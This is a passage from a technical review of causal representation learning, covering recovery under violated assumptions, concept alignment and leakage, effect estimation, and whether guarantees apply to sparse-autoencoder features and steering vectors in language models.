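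These comparisons are less independent than the light-tunnel test because Sufficient Change and IDOL, the best methods on images and videos, share authors with the benchmark. They also didn't include CITRIS or any of its successors, so they provide little evidence about methods that rely on known interventions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations lack natural noise, such as variation between sensors, which may have caused the contrastive method to fail in the tunnel.

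Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CausalVerse, later used it to study how the choice of training task affects results. They combined causal constraints with three kinds of task: rebuilding the image, matching related images, and filling in hidden parts. How much the constraints helped depended strongly on the task. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the constraints and paid too little attention to the training task. The light-tunnel results support this view, because two of the three methods tested there seem to have failed in training.

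### When an assumption is almost true

No real dataset satisfies every assumption exactly, so users need to know how quickly recovery worsens as the violations grow. Most of the theorems cover only the exact case. One exception is the approximate guarantee for do-interventions when the mixing isn't polynomial. Two small linear examples show what can happen in other cases.

Take the two lamps from the iVAE section. In session 0, both brightnesses are Gaussian with variance 1. In session 1, the variance of Z1 rises to v. The learner assumes that the lamps are independent in both sessions, but in session 1 a shared power supply gives them a small covariance ε. She looks for two axes that are uncorrelated in both sessions. Session 0 is a round cloud, so it allows any perpendicular pair. In session 1, the only such pair consists of the cloud's longest and shortest directions. These differ from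 the true axes by an angle φ, where

tan(2φ) = 2ε / (v − 1)

Suppose ε = 0.05. If v = 2, the angle is about 3 degrees, and the first recovered coordinate is almost pure Z1, with a weight of 0.05 on Z2. If v = 1.1, the angle is 22.5 degrees, and the coordinate becomes 0.92·Z1 + 0.38·Z2. The same violation does far more harm when the sessions barely differ, so its size matters only relative to the differences between environments. A small sample has a similar effect, because a chance covariance of about 0.05 is typical with 400 photographs.

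The learner gets no warning either way. The recovered coordinates are exactly uncorrelated in both sessions, so her model fits perfectly.

An intervention can also be imperfect. An attempt to disconnect the sensor from the lamp might leave a fraction δ of the lamp's influence, so that Z2 := δ·Z1 + V. A learner who has already recovered the brightness and believes the intervention was perfect will look for a coordinate that is unrelated to Z1 in the photographs from this intervention, and will find Z2 − δ·Z1. In the untouched photographs, where Z2 = Z1 + e, this coordinate has a correlation of 0.999 with the true reading if δ = 0.1. If she mistakes tinted glass, with δ = 0.5, for a perfect intervention, the correlation is still 0.95. The error grows gradually with δ. But with δ = 0.5, the supposed reading falls by half a unit when the lamp brightens by one unit and the needle is held fixed.

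### Gene perturbations

Biologists can perform many interventions but have no list of the true variables, as in the single-cell CRISPR experiments from earlier sections, known as Perturb-seq. Moran and Aragam describe three kinds of alteration: a knockout disables a gene, a knockdown reduces its activity, and an activation increases it. A knockdown is like the imperfectly disconnected sensor, because the gene may still respond to the genes that regulate it.

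Biologists know which gene they targeted, but usually not which hidden programme this affects or how many programmes exist. They can't compute an MCC or an R² against the true hidden variables, so researchers judge these models by their predictions. Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues, whose theorem covers soft interventions, applied their method to Perturb-seq data and tested whether it could predict the effect of altering two genes together. Moran and Aragam cite this work as an example of causal representation learning on real data.

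A correct prediction would help a biologist decide which pairs of genes to alter next. It would also support the assumption that the two alterations combine as the model describes. But it wouldn't show that the recovered variables are the true ones. Suppose each alteration shifts the average of some hidden variables, and the measurements are a linear function of those variables. If a gene's average activity is 10 in untouched cells, 7 after one alteration and 12 after another, the model predicts 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 for both together. A model that mixes the hidden variables in any invertible linear way gives the same answer, because its decoder undoes the mixing. A biologist could also compute the 9 directly from the three averages, without any hidden variables.

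More complicated models have the same problem. Yi and colleagues' result on log-density ratios implies that, under their assumptions, models that agree on the untouched data and on each separate intervention must also agree on the combination, even if their variables differ. Testing the combination may show that all of these models are wrong, for instance because the two genes interact in a way that none of them allows, but it can't show which model has the right variables. At a minimum, a hidden-variable model should predict the combination better than adding the separate effects does.

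Mixed variables are good enough for some purposes. Yao and colleagues call a representation causally valid for a particular calculation if replacing the true variables with the recovered ones doesn't change the result. Suppose a cell's size and stage of growth affect both the gene programme under study and the outcome. A biologist can adjust for them using a block that mixes the two, as long as the block keeps all the information about both. But if she wants the programme's average effect on the outcome and the recovered coordinate distorts the programme's scale, she needs a direct measurement or other information about the scale.

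## Why would recovered causal variables make a model easier to understand?

A neural network can generate convincing photographs of the lamp and sensor even if nobody can find the part of it that represents the lamp. A model built around the causal variables would have a distinct part for the lamp. Moran and Aragam argue for building generative models this way "from the ground up". *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) also describes causal representation learning as a way to build models that are interpretable by design.

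### The argument

People usually explain what they see by its causes. An identifiable representation contains those causes, up to their order and scale. A person could therefore read a coordinate to learn what the model represents, or change it and know what effect that would have. For example, Moran and Aragam describe an ideal image model in which changing the style coordinate changes a picture's style but not its content.

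The alternative to recovering causal variables is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. Moran and Aragam cite work showing that such explanations may not match what the network computes, and a proof that many explanation methods are no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. They add that explanations of a model are hard to certify when the model isn't identifiable, because networks that store different variables can fit the same photographs.

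This last point matters most to a scientist who wants to learn about the lamp. An engineer may only want to know what one network does. That network has definite weights, so an explanation of it can be correct even if a different network would have fitted the data equally well.

### Do people think in these variables?

Causal variables can be hard to understand. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) distinguish the true variables behind the data from the concepts a person uses. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. In their view, "redness" isn't one of these causes, yet almost everybody understands it. Concepts also differ between people, and a term a doctor needs in an explanation may mean nothing to her patient.

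Redness is arguably a cause too, at a coarser level of description, because it affects the pixels in a photograph of the apple. As the resistor example showed, a system can have several reasonable lists of variables. A recovery theorem recovers the variables that the available interventions separate, whether or not people find them natural, such as the box rather than the position of the ball in the CITRIS example. An experimenter who dims lamps and moves needles will probably get variables she recognises, but a biologist who alters genes may get a programme that nobody has named.

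Moran and Aragam accept that identifiability isn't enough for interpretability. They distinguish whether a recovered variable can be interpreted at all from whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability helps make a variable interpretable, and so does knowing which measurements it affects. If a variable mainly affects genes with a shared function, a biologist can name it after that function. But "meaningful" has no formal definition, and even "size" can refer to physical size, file size or population size. Moran and Aragam therefore suggest adding concept labels or other annotations to the data.

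Rajendran and colleagues build the user's concepts into the data and give up on recovering every hidden variable. To study the concept "red", for example, a researcher starts with a large collection of images and filters it to keep mostly those with dark red objects. A simple concept is a direction a in the space of hidden variables, and its value for an image is the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩. If p(z) is the density of the hidden variables in the full collection, the density after filtering is

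p_C(z) ∝ q(b − ⟨a, z⟩) · p(z)

where b is the value the researcher wants and q describes how imprecise the filtering is. Filtering for red may also make apples more common. But the log-density ratio between the two collections depends only on the concept's value, which makes it useful for recovery, as in the iVAE proof.

Under further assumptions, Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 environments are enough to recover the values of n simple concepts, each up to scale and shift. In a scene with 100 hidden variables, five environments would be enough for a user interested in three concepts, whereas most earlier guarantees would require about 100.

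The approach depends on people to label which images show the concept before training starts. Rajendran and colleagues also don't assume that their hidden variables are the true mechanism behind the data. The user gets a coordinate for the concept she asked for, but the theorem doesn't imply that changing that coordinate corresponds to an intervention in the world.

### Giving the coordinates names

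Even a theorem that separates all the variables leaves their order unknown, so a person still has to work out which coordinate represents the lamp. Marconato and colleagues make this step the basis of their account of interpretability. They call a representation aligned with a person's concepts if she can transfer the names of her concepts to its coordinates without changing what the names mean. In the simplest case, changing one concept doesn't affect the others, and alignment has two conditions:

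- Each coordinate depends on only one of her concepts, apart from independent noise, and every concept has at least one coordinate.
- As the concept increases, the average value of its coordinate always rises or always falls.

The condition on mixing is provably equivalent to disentanglement. Monotonicity is an extra requirement, because a disentangled coordinate could still scramble a concept's values, for example by giving a dim lamp and a bright lamp the same number. For a single continuous variable, elementwise recovery by a continuous function rules this out. The strongest recovery theorems therefore guarantee alignment with the true variables, but not necessarily with the concepts of someone who divides the scene up differently.

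Marconato and colleagues describe name transfer as a game. The person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display for each coordinate of the representation. She turns one knob at a time and watches which displays change. The table applies this to the lamp and sensor, where the needle follows the lamp unless somebody moves it by hand:

| Recovered coordinates | Change when the lamp knob goes up by 1 | Change when the needle knob goes up by 1 |
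|---|---|---|
| (−3·Z2, 0.5·Z1) | (−3, +0.5) | (−3, 0) |
| (Z1 + Z2, Z1 − Z2) | (+2, 0) | (+1, −1) |

In the top row, one coordinate responds to the lamp knob but not to the needle knob, so it must be the brightness. The other responds to both, as the reading should, although it decreases as the reading increases. In the bottom row, no coordinate responds to the lamp knob alone, so she can't identify either one as the brightness.

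In practice, the person usually has labelled examples instead of knobs. Recovering an aligned representation doesn't name its variables, but it can greatly reduce the number of examples she needs to name them. Suppose she has ten yes-or-no concepts. If each corresponds to its own coordinate, changing each concept once is enough to match them all to their coordinates. If the representation scrambles the concepts in an arbitrary invertible way, she may need an example of every combination, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples.

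Once the person has named the coordinates, she can predict what changing one will do only if the model also has the right causal relations. Suppose a model recovers both the brightness and the reading but has no arrow between them. If she raises the brightness coordinate and lets the model compute the rest, the reading stays the same, although brightening the real lamp would raise it. Marconato and colleagues therefore add a consistency condition based on causal abstraction. She must get the same answer whether she works out an intervention's effect in her own terms and then translates the result, or translates the intervention first and lets the model compute its effect.

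Changing one coordinate while holding the others fixed, then decoding the image, doesn't test this. In the lamp scene, it produces a brighter lamp with an unchanged needle, which corresponds to controlling both variables at once.

Many theorems show only that blocks of variables can be separated from each other, so Marconato and colleagues also define alignment for blocks. Each block of coordinates must match one block of concepts, and a person must be able to follow how the two are related. A person could probably follow a rotation of an object's two position coordinates, but would have more trouble with a block that mixes the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, even if no information is lost. Whether people can follow a particular transformation depends on their knowledge and abilities, so researchers would have to test it in user studies.

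Alignment doesn't have to be perfect, since people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently. It also doesn't have to cover every concept. An explanation of how a model classifies apples needs "red" to be aligned but not "blue". Even with good alignment, an explanation can overload or confuse the reader.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

An interpretable encoder doesn't explain a predictor that also uses other information. Suppose an alarm system receives the recovered brightness and reading as well as the original photograph. Its weights on the two recovered variables don't show how it uses the photograph.

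A concept bottleneck model removes this extra route. It predicts a set of concepts, usually learned from labelled examples, then computes its answer from those concepts alone, typically with a simple linear formula. If the alarm score is twice the brightness minus the reading, a brightness of 3 and a reading of 1 contribute 6 and −1. The user can see both contributions, and can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

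Bottlenecks also help with faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects what the model actually does. Marconato and colleagues stress that faithfulness is separate from alignment. A method that extracts concepts from an existing network can describe the network accurately in terms nobody understands, or use familiar concepts that misdescribe it.

A bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels, so they have names from the start, and training doesn't require interventions. But the labels usually come from a general dataset, so the person reading the explanation may attach a different meaning to the same name. Accurate labels also don't prevent concept leakage, in which a concept's coordinate carries information about something else.

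Suppose the label records only whether the lamp is on. When the lamp is on, the model might output 0.95 if the needle is high and 0.90 if it is low. Both values count as "on", so the model looks perfectly accurate, but the next layer can use the difference to detect the needle's position. If it does, an explanation would attribute to the lamp a decision that depended on the needle.

Marconato and colleagues describe a test with pictures of simple shapes. Researchers train an encoder to recognise shape and size from full labels, with every shape in the centre of the picture, then freeze the encoder and move the shapes towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. If the shape and size coordinates predict the corner better than chance, they contain information about position. This can happen because position never varied during training, so nothing trained the encoder to ignore it.

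They measure leakage with a label that depends only on things the concepts should not contain. The researcher sets these things independently of the concepts, so that correlations between them can't produce a misleading score. Leakage is then

Λ = (best average log-likelihood using the concepts) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

If the label is a fair coin flip, the best average log-likelihood without the concepts is −0.69. If a predictor using the concepts is right 80% of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.8, the average rises to −0.50, so the leakage is 0.19.

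Researchers disagree about why leakage happens. Some blame the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts, as in the lamp example. Marconato and colleagues attribute it more generally to a failure to separate the concepts from everything else, and they prove that concepts containing no information about the irrelevant factors have zero leakage. They also argue that zero leakage implies the concepts contain no such information, but the inequality they use is in the wrong direction. For example, if the label depends only on an object's horizontal position, a shape coordinate that also encodes the vertical position will show no leakage, so testing a single label can't show that a concept is free of information about other factors.

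GlanceNets, a model that Marconato, Passerini and Teso published in 2022, combines the two approaches. It uses a variational autoencoder to separate the variables, guided by some concept labels, and gives no answer for inputs that contain concepts absent from its training data. The researchers say it is the only bottleneck model they know of that explicitly aims for alignment. But it aligns with the variables behind the data, not with a particular person's concepts. The researchers also say the model isn't enough when the concepts affect each other, as the lamp and sensor do.

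### Using recovered variables to estimate effects

A person may want to use a recovered variable in a calculation as well as understand it. People often want to calculate the average treatment effect, which is the average change in an outcome when somebody intervenes to change a treatment. If g is the formula for this effect, Yao and colleagues call the recovered variables Ẑ causally valid when they give the same result as the true variables Z, so that g(Ẑ) = g(Z).

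This condition generally fails when the treatment and the outcome are known only up to scale. If the true effect is a, and the encoder multiplies the treatment by α1 and the outcome by α2, the calculation returns

(α2 / α1) · a

In the lamp scene, raising the brightness by one unit raises the reading by one unit, so a = 1. With the recovered coordinates 0.5·Z1 and −3·Z2, the estimate of a is −3/0.5 = −6. Both the size and the sign are wrong, even though the encoder has separated the two variables perfectly.

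With nonlinear distortion, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign even if the recovered outcome increases with the true one. Suppose half of the untreated patients in a trial score 0 and half score 10, while every treated patient scores 6. The treatment raises the average from 5 to 6. If the encoder returns the square of the score, the averages are 50 without treatment and 36 with it, so the treatment seems to lower the outcome. Squaring preserves the order of these scores, so the recovered outcome still meets the conditions for alignment and can be easy to name, even though it gives the wrong effect.

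Confounders are more forgiving. A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, so a researcher has to adjust for it to make a fair comparison. Suppose doctors record which patients received a drug and how long each stayed in hospital, but the severity of the illness has to be recovered from scans:

| Severity | Untreated patients | Average stay, untreated | Treated patients | Average stay, treated |
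|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 days | 20 | 8 days |
| 2 | 20 | 20 days | 80 | 18 days |

Among patients with equally severe illness, the drug shortens the hospital stay by two days. Overall, though, treated patients stay four days longer on average than untreated patients (16 days versus 12), because the doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with severe illness.

Now suppose the encoder returns the cube of the severity, so the two groups have the values 1 and 8. Each group contains the same patients as before, so the adjusted effect is still minus two days. Yao and colleagues prove that we can adjust for any invertible function of the confounders in place of the confounders themselves, even if nobody can interpret it, like the earlier mixture of cell size and stage of growth. We can also use an invertible function of an instrument in place of the instrument, which is a variable that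 affects the outcome only through the treatment and is unrelated to the hidden confounders.

The method of adjustment still matters. Suppose the severity W is standard normal, the dose is T = W + n, where n is an independent standard normal variable, and the outcome is T + W plus noise. The true effect of one unit of the dose is 1. Ignoring severity gives an estimate of 1.5, and a linear regression on the dose and W³ gives about 1.29. To get 1 from the dose and W³, the regression must be flexible enough to undo the cube. Yao and colleagues say that such transformations don't affect adjustment by linear regression, but their proof covers the general adjustment formula, which doesn't assume linearity.

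## Do the guarantees carry over to the features of language models?

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's activations. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so researchers look for features in them, such as a direction that tracks whether a sentence is positive. If the theory of causal representation learning applied to activations, a feature could be guaranteed to represent only one concept.

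The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds x by adding up one direction for each active feature:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty on the feature values. The TopK version instead keeps only the k largest values. The training data contain no labels or interventions, so any guarantee has to come from the assumption that few features are active at once.

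### What changes inside a trained network

Nobody has a list of the true variables behind a network's activations or knows how many there are, whereas a lamp has a brightness whether or not anyone recovers it from photographs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, therefore suggest asking what can be distinguished through the available interactions with a network. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

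Most of the theorems also assume that two different states never produce the same observation. This fails if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as many researchers believe language models do. For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so the activations are the same when all three features are active with strength 1 as when none is. If at most one feature is active at a time, the activations determine which one it is and how strong it is once the directions are known, but the learner still has to find the directions. Classical results on sparse coding guarantee that it can do so when the directions are nearly perpendicular, which may not be true for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness.

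Crowded features also interfere with each other. In the example, if each feature is measured by projecting the activations onto its direction, the measured values of the other two fall by 0.5 whenever the first rises by 1. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove an upper bound on the unintended effect of changing a feature, which grows with the squared overlaps between directions. No arrangement can remove these overlaps entirely. With d features in m dimensions, when one feature changes by one unit, the squared changes in the measured values of all the others add up to at least d/m − 1 on average. This minimum is 0.5 in the example and about 27 for an SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 2,304 dimensions, even though the typical overlap between two of the SAE's features can be as low as 0.02.

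Miller and colleagues trained such an SAE with a penalty on overlaps, inserted it into the middle of Gemma 2 2B and adjusted the rest of the network to work with it. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems didn't drop significantly. When they swapped a feature representing the name Mike with one representing the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. They report that the penalty made such changes more isolated. However, the procedure produces a new network that is easier to edit, and its features may differ from those of the original.

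A feature that tracks sentiment may help us understand the text, how the network computes its answer, or both. We can intervene on the text by rewriting a review to make it negative, or on the network by changing its activations while it processes the original review. Most of the theorems in earlier sections concern the process that generates the data, so they are of little help in determining which features the network uses.

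### Learning from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) adapts a recovery theorem to activations by comparing pairs of texts. The texts in each pair differ in several concepts, and no labels identify which ones. For example, descriptions of a pretty pink matte frame and an ugly grey metallic one differ in tone, colour and texture, but not in object.

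They assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the activations z are a linear function of the concepts c, so z = A·c. The difference between the activations for two texts is then

δz = A·δc

where δc lists how much each concept changed. Concepts that stay the same drop out. The network may therefore represent millions of concepts, as long as the number that vary within pairs is no larger than the number of dimensions.

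A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) has a linear encoder r and a linear decoder q, each with an added constant. Training minimises

E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖² subject to E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. In other words, the model must rebuild the difference in activations using at most β concept changes per pair on average. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
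- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent.
- The observed changes span every combination of the varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second. The sizes of the changes must also follow a continuous distribution.

The first three assumptions determine the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixture. If β equals the true average number of changes and the encoder has one coordinate per varying concept, the fourth assumption removes the mixing, and the learner recovers each concept's change up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is a steering vector, a direction that changes one concept when added to the activations.

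For example, suppose half the pairs change only the tone and half change only the topic. The true description has one non-zero entry per pair. Another description, which uses the sum and difference of the two changes, rebuilds the activations just as well, but it has two non-zero entries per pair, so setting β = 1 rules it out.

Now suppose every pair changes both concepts. The true description and its rival then both have two non-zero entries per pair, so sparsity can't distinguish them. A user who adds one of the resulting steering vectors may change tone and topic together. If the two concepts also change in a fixed proportion, the data contain only one direction of change, and a single coordinate represents both. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help in either case. The learner needs pairs in which one concept changes alone, just as CITRIS needs interventions that don't always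 occur together.

In practice, nobody knows β or the number of varying concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues replaced the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise, and, in the language-model experiments, gave the encoder as many coordinates as there are activations. The theorem doesn't cover this setting. In a separate test, adding coordinates beyond the number of varying concepts made steering more accurate but lowered the MCC substantially.

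The table shows MCCs for Gemma 2 2B. GemmaScope is a published collection of ordinary SAEs trained on a large amount of text, and a linear probe is a classifier trained with concept labels.

| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
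| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Professional biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's clearest advantage is on the two correlated concepts, in a simple dataset of single words where the researchers controlled what varied. On the refusal data, the SSAE's lead over GemmaScope is smaller than the variation between SSAE training runs (0.04), and the probe does far better than both. All the scores come from picking the best match among many coordinates, which can inflate an MCC.

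Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues also learned a steering vector that turns English words for occupations into French, and tested it on words for household objects. It transferred well, whereas vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and don't claim that SSAEs are always better than SAEs.

### Recovering only the chosen concepts

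The concept theory of Rajendran and colleagues also avoids the problem of an unknown number of features, but does so by recovering only the concepts a user asks for. It has nearly the same requirement as the SSAE theorem. For any two concepts, the user needs a dataset filtered for the first but not the second. Rajendran and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two to four chosen concepts among three to eight hidden variables, using one more filtered dataset than there were concepts. The R² was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the MCC was between 0.86 and 0.98.

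They then tried to make LLaMA, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, answer questions more truthfully. They started from an existing method that averages the differences in activations between true and false answers to the same questions, then adds this average to the model's activations as it generates text. Their theory suggests why averaging works. Suppose the differences for three questions are (1, 0.5), (1, −0.3) and (1, −0.2), where the first number is the change in truthfulness and the second is the change in some other concept. The average is (1, 0), so only truthfulness remains. But if the true answers were always longer, the average would also include length.

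Their new version gives more weight to training questions that resemble the current one. It raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing version and 25.8% for a random direction. But the model's average loss when predicting text rose from 2.16 to 2.61, which makes the correct next token about 36% less probable (as a geometric mean). The experiment shows that the direction has some effect on truthfulness, but it doesn't test the recovery theorem, because Rajendran and colleagues assumed that the model already represented truth as a linear concept.

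### Features that track one concept but change several

A feature can respond to only one concept and still affect others when somebody changes it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) using computer-generated sentences labelled with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as science or news). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and varied how often two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, appeared together in the training data.

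They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Most features helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe usually needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Probes trained with labels identified the concepts much better than SAEs did, until the correlation between the two values exceeded 0.9.

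Among the autoencoders, SSAEs did best or nearly best, and their MCCs stayed stable even when the two values always appeared together. Mueller and colleagues write that the theory predicts this, but the theorem requires pairs in which one concept changes without the other, so something else must explain the stability. The MCCs may have stayed stable because other values of the two concepts, such as negative sentiment and the news domain, still varied separately.

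The researchers then chose the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much each value's log-odds changed. They calculated two ratios:

- Selectivity is a feature's effect on its own value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.
- Independence is the effect on a value of its own feature divided by the sum of the effects on it of the features for other concepts.

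Both use absolute changes, and higher is better. They can exceed 1.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
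| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. If they are spread evenly over the seven to nine values of the other concepts, each of those values changes roughly 40% as much as the target. Mueller and colleagues had expected high selectivity because the features looked well separated in the earlier tests. Despite its recovery theorem, the SSAE was less selective than the TopK version in every comparison.

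The effect of changing two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects weren't caused by features interacting with each other. This is compatible with mixing. In the lamp scene, the effects of changing the coordinates Z1 + Z2 and Z1 − Z2 also add up, although each coordinate changes both the brightness and the reading.

The features may have been the wrong ones to change. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. The changes may also have been too large, because five times the highest normal activation takes the network far outside its usual range. Smaller changes might be more selective.

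### Do different training runs find the same features?

Researchers can check whether two training runs find the same SAE features, even without a list of the true features to compare them with. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were.

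Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A user who trains only one SAE may therefore miss meaningful features that another run would have found.

Agreement depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs. In their tests, longer training increased agreement, while allowing more active features reduced it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features, 56%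 with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted stability fairly well, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

The unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. However, groups of them often covered the same small subspace in different runs. For example, if a concept occupies a plane, one SAE might describe it with two axes and another with the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. The individual features would differ even though both SAEs had found the same plane. In the terms of the earlier theory, the concept is then recovered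 as a block, and a user shouldn't attach separate meanings to its axes.

Stability doesn't show that a feature is the right one. For instance, iVAE can return the sensor's error instead of its reading in every successful run.

Automatic explanations have a similar limitation. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, which researchers score by how well it predicts when the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to untrained Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the explanation scores were similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. The description of that feature may be accurate,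 but it describes the text and not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend always including a random network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that many problems arise because researchers draw conclusions that need stronger evidence than they have. They distinguish three levels of evidence, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

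| Level | What the researcher does | What she can conclude | What she can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse | The activations contain information about refusal | The model uses this information to decide |
| Interventional | Replaces the activations and measures how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
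| Counterfactual | Takes one harmful prompt that the model answered, and finds a change that would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work for other prompts |

A high explanation score or a low reconstruction error is associational evidence, while the experiments in which Mueller and colleagues changed features provide interventional evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This doesn't show that half the findings were wrong, because they classified claims by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

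Counterfactual questions are in some ways easier to answer about a network than about a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with different activations. But to change a concept, she first has to know how the activations represent it. For example, to find out whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, she needs to know which activations to change and how, and to decide what to keep fixed.

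### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction, on which Marconato and colleagues based their consistency condition, is also a way to test a proposed correspondence between activations and concepts. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, states which activations represent each of its variables, and checks whether interventions on the two have the same effect. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, illustrate it with a small language model trained to compute

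o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3

where each of o1, o2 and o3 is true or false. The algorithm might first compute o4 = (o1 and o2), and then o5 = (o4 or o3). To test whether certain activations represent o4, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies those activations from the second run into the first. Suppose o4 and o3 are both false for the first input, and o4 is true for the second. The algorithm's answer for the first input changes from false to true when o4 is replaced, so the network's answer should change too. The proportion of input pairs for which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

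A variable may not correspond to individual activations, so a method called distributed alignment search rotates the activations and learns which subspace to swap, without changing the network's weights.

An accuracy well above chance can be misleading. Li, Tan and colleagues found activations that seemed to represent the final answer, o5, with an accuracy of about 0.78. If these activations represented only o3, a swap would make the network combine o3 from the second input with o4 from the first. Its answer would be wrong only when the second input's o3 is false and the two inputs have different values of o4. If o1, o2 and o3 are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in 0.5 × 0.375 = 19% of cases, so the accuracy would be 0.81, while activations with no effect on the answer would score 0.53.

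To find out what was going wrong, Li, Tan and colleagues divided the inputs into two groups within which swaps worked almost perfectly. o4 was always false in one group and always true in the other. They concluded that o4 was missing from their hypothesis, added it, and repeated the procedure to recover the rest of the algorithm. They chose this task because a network could also compute the answer as (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), so you can't tell from correct answers alone which algorithm it uses.

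In 2025, critics raised a more general objection, that a sufficiently flexible map can align a network with almost any algorithm. For example, suppose an early layer stores o1, o2 and o3, and the network hasn't combined them yet. A flexible map could calculate "o1 and o2" from the stored values and label the result o4. To set o4 to true, it would set both o1 and o2 to true, and to set o4 to false, it would set one of them to false. The rest of the network would then give the answers the algorithm predicts. The test would report perfect accuracy for o4 in that layer, and the researcher would attribute to the network a computation that the map had done.

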